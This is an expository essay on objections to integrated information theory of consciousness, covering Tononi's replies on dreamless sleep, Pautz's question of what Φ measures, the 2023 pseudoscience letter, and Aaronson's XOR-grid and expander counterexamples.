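Integrated information theory also makes it difficult to treat a very small amount of consciousness as none. Tononi and his colleagues describe a "great divide of being" between things that exist for themselves, which are conscious, and things that exist only for an observer. Every complex, however tiny, meets their requirements for the conscious side, so if a photodiode is a complex, it belongs on the same side as a person. Yet they call the smallest complexes "ontological dust" and say that these are not conscious in any meaningful way.

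### The dreamless sleeper

Tononi himself has also asked how a photodiode can have experience if a person in dreamless sleep seems to have none. The sleeper's brain still contains billions of living neurons with plenty of feedback among them.

Tononi replies that Φ may fall nonlinearly, so that a modest change in the brain makes it collapse. He adds that people may be poor judges of very low levels of consciousness and may mistake them for none at all.

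There is some evidence for the kind of collapse that Tononi has in mind. Tononi and Boly explain that in slow-wave sleep, a neuron that becomes active soon falls silent for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, largely regardless of its input. When researchers electrically stimulated the cortex of people with epilepsy who were awake, they set off a chain of linked activity. In slow-wave sleep, the same stimulus produced a stereotyped wave and a period of silence, after which activity resumed without any consistent relation to the stimulus. On IIT's account, the main complex has broken up into many small ones.

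According to Tononi and Boly, under the 2023 formulas a complex of two units can have a Φ of at most 14 ibits, a complex of four units at most about 5,000, and a complex of 1,024 units at most roughly 10^(10^307). Nobody has shown that a brain comes anywhere near these limits. But if Φ grows even remotely this fast with size, a brain that splits into small complexes would lose nearly all of its Φ.

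The claim about poor judgement is weaker. Tononi and Boly compare a small complex to something at −270 °C, which is about three degrees above absolute zero but not meaningfully warm. They write that each fragment of the sleeping brain would feel like "hardly anything at all", which they think agrees with people's sense of having lost consciousness.

But if the main complex has broken up, no single subject remains to have a faint experience and misjudge it. Each fragment would be a separate subject, and the person who wakes up is none of them. That person would remember nothing whether the fragments had felt nothing, hardly anything or a great deal. Dreamless sleep is therefore compatible with a conscious photodiode but provides no evidence for one. The estimate of how little a fragment feels comes entirely from the formula.

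### What is an amount of consciousness?

Tononi's replies assume that consciousness comes in amounts, and Pautz asks what this means. If alcohol halved the Φ of someone's brain, IIT would predict that the person's level of consciousness had halved too. We can't test that prediction without knowing what a level of consciousness is apart from Φ. Pautz considers five possible meanings of "level of consciousness" and finds a problem with each.

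| Possible meaning | Example | Why Pautz doubts that Φ measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | A rock concert compared with a barely audible noise | Tononi says that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious |
| Complexity | A Paris street compared with a smell of mint | The blank wall is a simple sight as well |
| Determinacy | A tomato seen directly compared with one at the edge of vision | Determinacy has a maximum, and Φ does not |
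| Access | How much of an experience a person can use in thought and action | Access has a maximum too, and a simple circuit has no thought to use it in |
| Repertoire | How many different experiences a person could have | Someone who lost the sense of smell while watching a white screen would drop a level, though the experience stayed the same |

Pautz writes that until IIT's proponents say what Φ measures about a system's consciousness, they might as well claim that it measures the consciousness's "bling-value". His objection applies to the photodiode, because "1 bit of consciousness" means little unless we know what the device has 1 bit of.

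Tononi and Boly call the quantity a degree of intrinsic existence, and The MIT Press Reader likewise describes integrated information as how much a thing exists. This is not much clearer, because it is hard to see how one experience could exist more than another. Tononi and Boly's account of visual space suggests a better answer. They argue that seeing even an empty wall requires a person to experience countless regions of space and how these overlap and contain one another, so a sight that is easy to describe has an enormous structure. An amount of consciousness could then be an amount of experienced structure, and the photodiode would have little of it because its experience has so few parts and relations.

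This would answer Pautz's reason for rejecting complexity, and it makes the claim about the photodiode easier to understand, though not much easier to test. Tononi and Boly hold that people cannot remember or report most of the structure of their experience, so what people report is only a limited check on Φ.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. News reports had recently covered a large experiment that compared IIT's predictions with those of a rival theory. The signatories objected that the press had presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory when its central claims remained untested. They also objected to the theory's panpsychist commitments.

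Klincewicz and colleagues defended the charge in a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* They argued that IIT's core claims cannot be tested even in principle, and objected that it attributes consciousness to very simple systems. Tononi and many colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* They described the dispute as a clash between two paradigms, one that explains consciousness by what a system does and one that begins with experience itself.

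The photodiode makes IIT look strange, but that does not make the theory unscientific. A more serious charge is that IIT's core claims are untestable. This is partly right about the photodiode, which cannot report whether it has experiences. But IIT also makes predictions about people that could turn out to be false. Besides the one about silent neurons, Tononi and Boly predict that gradually weakening the connection between the brain's hemispheres would suddenly split a single consciousness in two after some very small change. In an experiment they describe, researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the corresponding parts of the visual cortex. Participants then saw the space between two other spots as contracted, as IIT had predicted.

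Such results support the idea that the brain's wiring shapes how space feels, but one could accept that idea without believing that every complex has an experience. Pautz raises a similar doubt about the perturbational complexity index, a measure of brain complexity that IIT inspired and that is based on the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. He cites researchers who object that the index is not directly related to Φ. If they are right, even a very reliable index gives little support to what IIT implies about a photodiode.

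## Aaronson's objection that simple circuits would be more conscious than people

In May 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that it "would be fine" if IIT implied that some simple devices are slightly conscious. But IIT also uses Φ to measure how conscious a system is, and he objected that very simple circuits could have far more Φ than a human brain.

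Aaronson treats IIT as an attempt to solve what he calls the "pretty-hard problem" of consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. The pretty-hard problem is only to say which physical systems are conscious, in a way that agrees with common sense in clear cases. A theory should count people as conscious, dogs as somewhat less conscious, and rocks as not conscious. If it gets these cases right, one might trust it about fetuses, coma patients and AI systems.

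### A matrix that mixes numbers

Aaronson's first example is a system that holds n numbers, each with p possible values. At each step it replaces every number with a weighted sum of all n, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The weights form a matrix with one row for each new number. He chose a matrix that mixes the numbers so thoroughly that every partition of the system loses a lot of information.

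In a small example, n = 4, p = 5, and the rows (1,1,1,1) and (1,2,4,3) each appear twice. The first two new numbers are both the sum of the old ones, modulo 5. The last two are both the first old number plus twice the second, four times the third and three times the fourth, again modulo 5. For example, the list 1, 0, 2, 4 becomes 2, 2, 1, 1.

The formula is close to Tononi's from 2004, so we randomise each side of a partition in turn. Suppose the partition separates the first two numbers from the last two. If the first two are random, the new third number takes all five values equally often, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The new fourth number adds nothing because it always equals the third. Randomising the last two instead also gives 2.32 bits.

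| Partition | Bits in both directions | Divided by the size of the smaller side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 | 9.29 | 4.64 |
| 1 and 4 from 2 and 3 | 9.29 | 4.64 |
| Any one number from the other three | 4.64 | 4.64 |

The first partition has the lowest ratio, so Φ is 2 log₂ 5, or about 4.64 bits, compared with 1 bit for the photodiode. In general, Φ is (n/2) log₂ p, half the information the numbers can hold.

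Φ therefore grows without limit as n increases. Aaronson wrote that at an n of about 10^14, it would exceed any plausible upper bound for the human brain. Since his matrix needs p to be larger than n, Φ would then be more than 2 × 10^15 bits. If each of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex counts as one on-off element, the same formula gives the cortex at most about 16 billion bits. A more detailed description of neurons would raise that limit, but it would have to raise it more than 100,000-fold to reach 2 × 10^15 bits.

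Yet the system only evaluates a polynomial at a series of points. CD and DVD players use the same mathematics to correct errors, and few people would take that as a sign of consciousness.

Aaronson repeated the rows because, if they are all different, every partition ties for the lowest ratio, and Φ can be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p depending on which partition is chosen. To get a definite answer, he had to make the system mix its numbers less. He called this an "ironic little hack" and took it as a sign that the definition of Φ is not robust.

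### Sparse circuits

In the matrix example, every number depends on every other, but no real component has 10^14 inputs. Aaronson therefore uses an expander graph, a sparse network in which every group of nodes, up to a certain size, is connected to a larger group of others. Each node can be a simple logic gate with as few as three wires, such as an XOR gate, which turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on. Any large group of gates has connections to many gates outside it, so dividing the network into two large parts always cuts many connections.

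Aaronson did not prove that such a circuit has a large Φ, though he was confident that someone could. In the comments he conceded that large expanders are hard to build because the wires take up so much space. But wiring takes up a lot of space in the brain too. Much of its interior is white matter, which mainly connects regions of grey matter near the surface. So if a lack of room for wiring limits the Φ of circuits, it limits the brain's as well.

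### Feedback and the newer formulas

Tononi pointed out in reply that Aaronson had used an older formula. A second technical reply is that Aaronson's circuits ran one way from input to output, which has meant a Φ of zero since the 2014 version of the theory. Aaronson answered the second point by running the circuit repeatedly on its own output, which he expected to leave Φ unchanged.

This requires physical wires from the outputs back to the inputs. In a later post, *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, Aaronson reports Tononi's view that a matrix has no Φ because it is a mathematical abstraction, and that only the circuits applying it have Φ. An ordinary computer running the calculation would therefore score low, as ordinary computers do under IIT. That rules out the easiest examples, but someone could still build a dedicated circuit with feedback.

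Nobody has calculated the Φ of a large matrix circuit or expander under the newer formulas, because exact calculations become impractical beyond about a dozen elements. For a small network of three XOR gates, *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) gives a Φ of 1.875 or 4.125 under the 2014 formula, depending on the network's state. The feedback photodiode has a Φ of 1 under the same formula.

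For the 2023 version, a proof now covers arbitrarily large circuits. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) studies a ring in which each unit's next state is the XOR of its own state and those of the next two units. If the ring has at least eight units and their number is not a multiple of three, the whole ring is a complex. When every unit is on, Φ is more than 26 million ibits for 20 units and more than 10^46 for 40. The ring never changes from that state, because the XOR of three "on" inputs is "on".

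This confirms Aaronson's claim that Φ can grow without limit in a trivial circuit, but it does not show that a ring anyone could build would have a higher Φ than a brain. The maximum possible Φ grows far faster with size than the ring's Φ does. To match the maximum for a complex of just 1,024 units, a ring would need more than 10^153 units, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows how close a brain comes to its maximum, but Tononi could still reply that rings don't threaten his theory.

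That reply might not work for grids. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2023) argues that random wiring lacks the symmetry needed for very high integrated information, and that densely connected grids are the best candidates for it. So under the 2023 formulas, a randomly wired expander may be a weaker counterexample than it was in 2014, and a regular grid may be a stronger one.

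### Tononi's conscious grid

Within days of Aaronson's post, Tononi sent him a 14-page reply titled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider". Aaronson shared the reply and responded to it in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that it did not have to be an expander. He himself raised the example of a flat square grid of XOR gates, which he said would be conscious too.

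Aaronson estimates that the grid's Φ is about √n, where n is the number of gates. A cut through the middle of a square grid severs only about √n connections, so Φ grows more slowly than in an expander, but still without limit. By this estimate, the grid would need more than 10^20 gates to exceed 16 billion bits, the maximum for the cortex under the older formula.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) notes in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that the grid can have this much Φ even with every gate at 0 and nothing changing, although a real grid would presumably need the same time delay in each gate. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, the slides for a talk, Aaronson (2019) asked whether such a grid would be to humans "as humans are to bacteria".

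Tononi's reply gives several reasons to accept that the grid is conscious. One is that Φ follows from axioms about experience, through postulates about what a physical system needs to have experiences. Aaronson answers that he is less sure of any of these postulates than that his toaster is not conscious. He also finds no derivation of Φ from the postulates, and asks why the formula keeps changing if they determine it.

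Under the formula Aaronson used, a straight row of gates has almost no Φ, however long it is, because a single cut can divide it. He found it arbitrary that a row should be unconscious and a grid conscious. Mayeux's ring is a row with its ends joined, and its Φ is enormous under the 2023 formulas, because Φ now measures the amount of causal structure rather than the information lost at the weakest cut. A reader who accepted the axioms in 2014 could not have deduced from them which of these two quantities was the amount of consciousness, though Tononi could say that the theory has improved since then.

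### The structure of empty space

Tononi bases another argument on the blank wall in his title. Seeing an empty wall is an experience with rich structure, as Tononi and Boly also describe. Tononi argues that something physical must account for all the spatial relations in the experience, and that a grid has the right kind of causal structure to do so.

Aaronson replied that seeing a wall may feel like something, but it doesn't follow that being a wall does. He later accepted that Tononi would not make such a crude mistake, but said he had not found a better reading of his argument.

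Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, clarify the argument by describing felt space as made up of "spots" of every size. Each spot overlaps others and contains or lies within others. Two spots can merge into a larger one, and their overlap can itself be a spot. Haun and Tononi analysed a simulated row of eight units, each connected to itself and its nearest neighbours. The row had 133 distinctions (causes and effects specified by parts of the system), and 117 of them were related to one another in the same ways as the spots. In a network with the same number of units and connections but nearly random wiring, none of the 153 distinctions had all of these relations.

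This is a reasonable hypothesis about why space feels extended, and it fits the grid-like layout of parts of the cortex that map visual space. It gives less support to the claim that a grid is conscious. Haun and Tononi did not calculate Φ, and they used noisy units that tended to keep their previous state, not XOR gates. More importantly, they found that a grid has a structure like that of felt space. To conclude from this that the grid feels anything, one must assume that having such a structure is enough for experience, which Aaronson denies.

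Aaronson had also asked why a row of gates should not be conscious, since looking at a rope gives an experience with plenty of structure. Haun and Tononi's main example is a row, and they find the same kind of structure in it as in a grid, only in one dimension. This makes the theory less arbitrary, but it also extends the argument for consciousness to even simpler circuits.

### The cerebellum and other evidence from the brain

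Tononi's reply also returns to the cerebellum, which IIT expects to have a low Φ. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness.

Aaronson asks how Tononi knows the cerebellum is not conscious, since it might have a rich experience that the rest of the brain cannot report. If Tononi dismisses this as implausible, he relies on the kind of intuition he tells others to ignore when they judge the grid. Aaronson says he would be a million times more inclined to call the cerebellum conscious than the grid.

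A reader of the post defended Tononi by pointing out that people who have lost their cerebellum can still say what they experience. This is evidence that the cerebellum lies outside the consciousness these people report, and IIT can correctly predict this without assuming anything about whether the cerebellum has a separate experience.

The defence works, but it limits what can be inferred from the cerebellum. A grid is not part of a person who can report what it contributes. To apply the evidence from the cerebellum to the grid, Tononi would need to show that Φ determines whether a thing has any experience at all, even if it cannot report. The cerebellum is evidence for that only if we assume it has no experience of its own, and then Aaronson can make the same assumption about the grid.

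The same limit applies to newer experiments. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The results, from 256 participants, matched some predictions of each theory but challenged both. The sustained synchronisation that IIT predicted within the back of the cortex did not appear, nor did the burst of activity that the workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. The experiment did not measure Φ. Even if the results had clearly favoured IIT, they would have concerned where and when the human brain supports experience, and we could have inferred little from them about circuits outside it.

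### Do clear cases settle what "consciousness" means?

Aaronson's main argument is that we learn what "consciousness" means from clear cases, such as people, who have it, and walls, which do not. A theory that gets these cases wrong is therefore not about consciousness. Similarly, if a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, we would conclude that it measured something else, not that we had been wrong about heat, because part of what "hot" means is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. On this view, a theory can still surprise us about less clear cases, such as fish or fetuses.

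In a comment on Aaronson's first post, Chalmers said that the argument gave him pause, but he distinguished two versions of the pretty-hard problem. One is to find a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious, and the other, which he cares more about, is to find a correct theory. If intuitions about particular systems are our only guide, a theory that violates them loses credibility. But there may be other guides, such as what introspection reveals and how simple a theory's principles are, and Tononi could argue that these outweigh the intuition about the grid.

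Aaronson replied that if the thousand wisest people in the world told him a bag of potato chips was more conscious than he was, he would conclude that they were using the word "conscious" differently. He could not think of any evidence that would convince him otherwise.

Another reader, Adam McKenty, questioned the comparison with heat. We can feel the heat of many objects, but each of us has direct access to only one consciousness. McKenty imagined people who had only ever felt heat from an electric kettle. They might find it obvious that a frying pan could never be hot, since it has no plug or switch. Aaronson agreed, but said his argument was about the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence.

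This weakens his argument. Everyone agrees that the grid shows no outward signs of consciousness, and the dispute is over whether it could have experience without them. A person can understand "experience" from their own case and then wonder whether a grid has any, so the meaning of the word does not rule it out. But the people with the kettle would also have no good reason to think that a frying pan *was* hot. Tononi needs evidence that Φ goes with experience outside brains, and none of the axioms, the blank wall or the cerebellum provides it.

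Pautz asks what an amount of consciousness is, and the question also applies to the grid. If the amount of consciousness is the amount of experienced structure, a huge grid might have an immense experience of empty space, with no thoughts or pain. That is still very strange, but the grid could then be "more conscious than a person" without having a superhuman mind.

Virgil Griffith, who did his PhD under Koch and spent more than six years working on IIT, agreed with Aaronson that a high Φ is at most necessary for consciousness. On this view, a grid's high Φ would not establish that it is conscious, though a low Φ would still count against consciousness in a patient or a computer. Tononi cannot accept this without giving up his central claim that consciousness and integrated information are identical.
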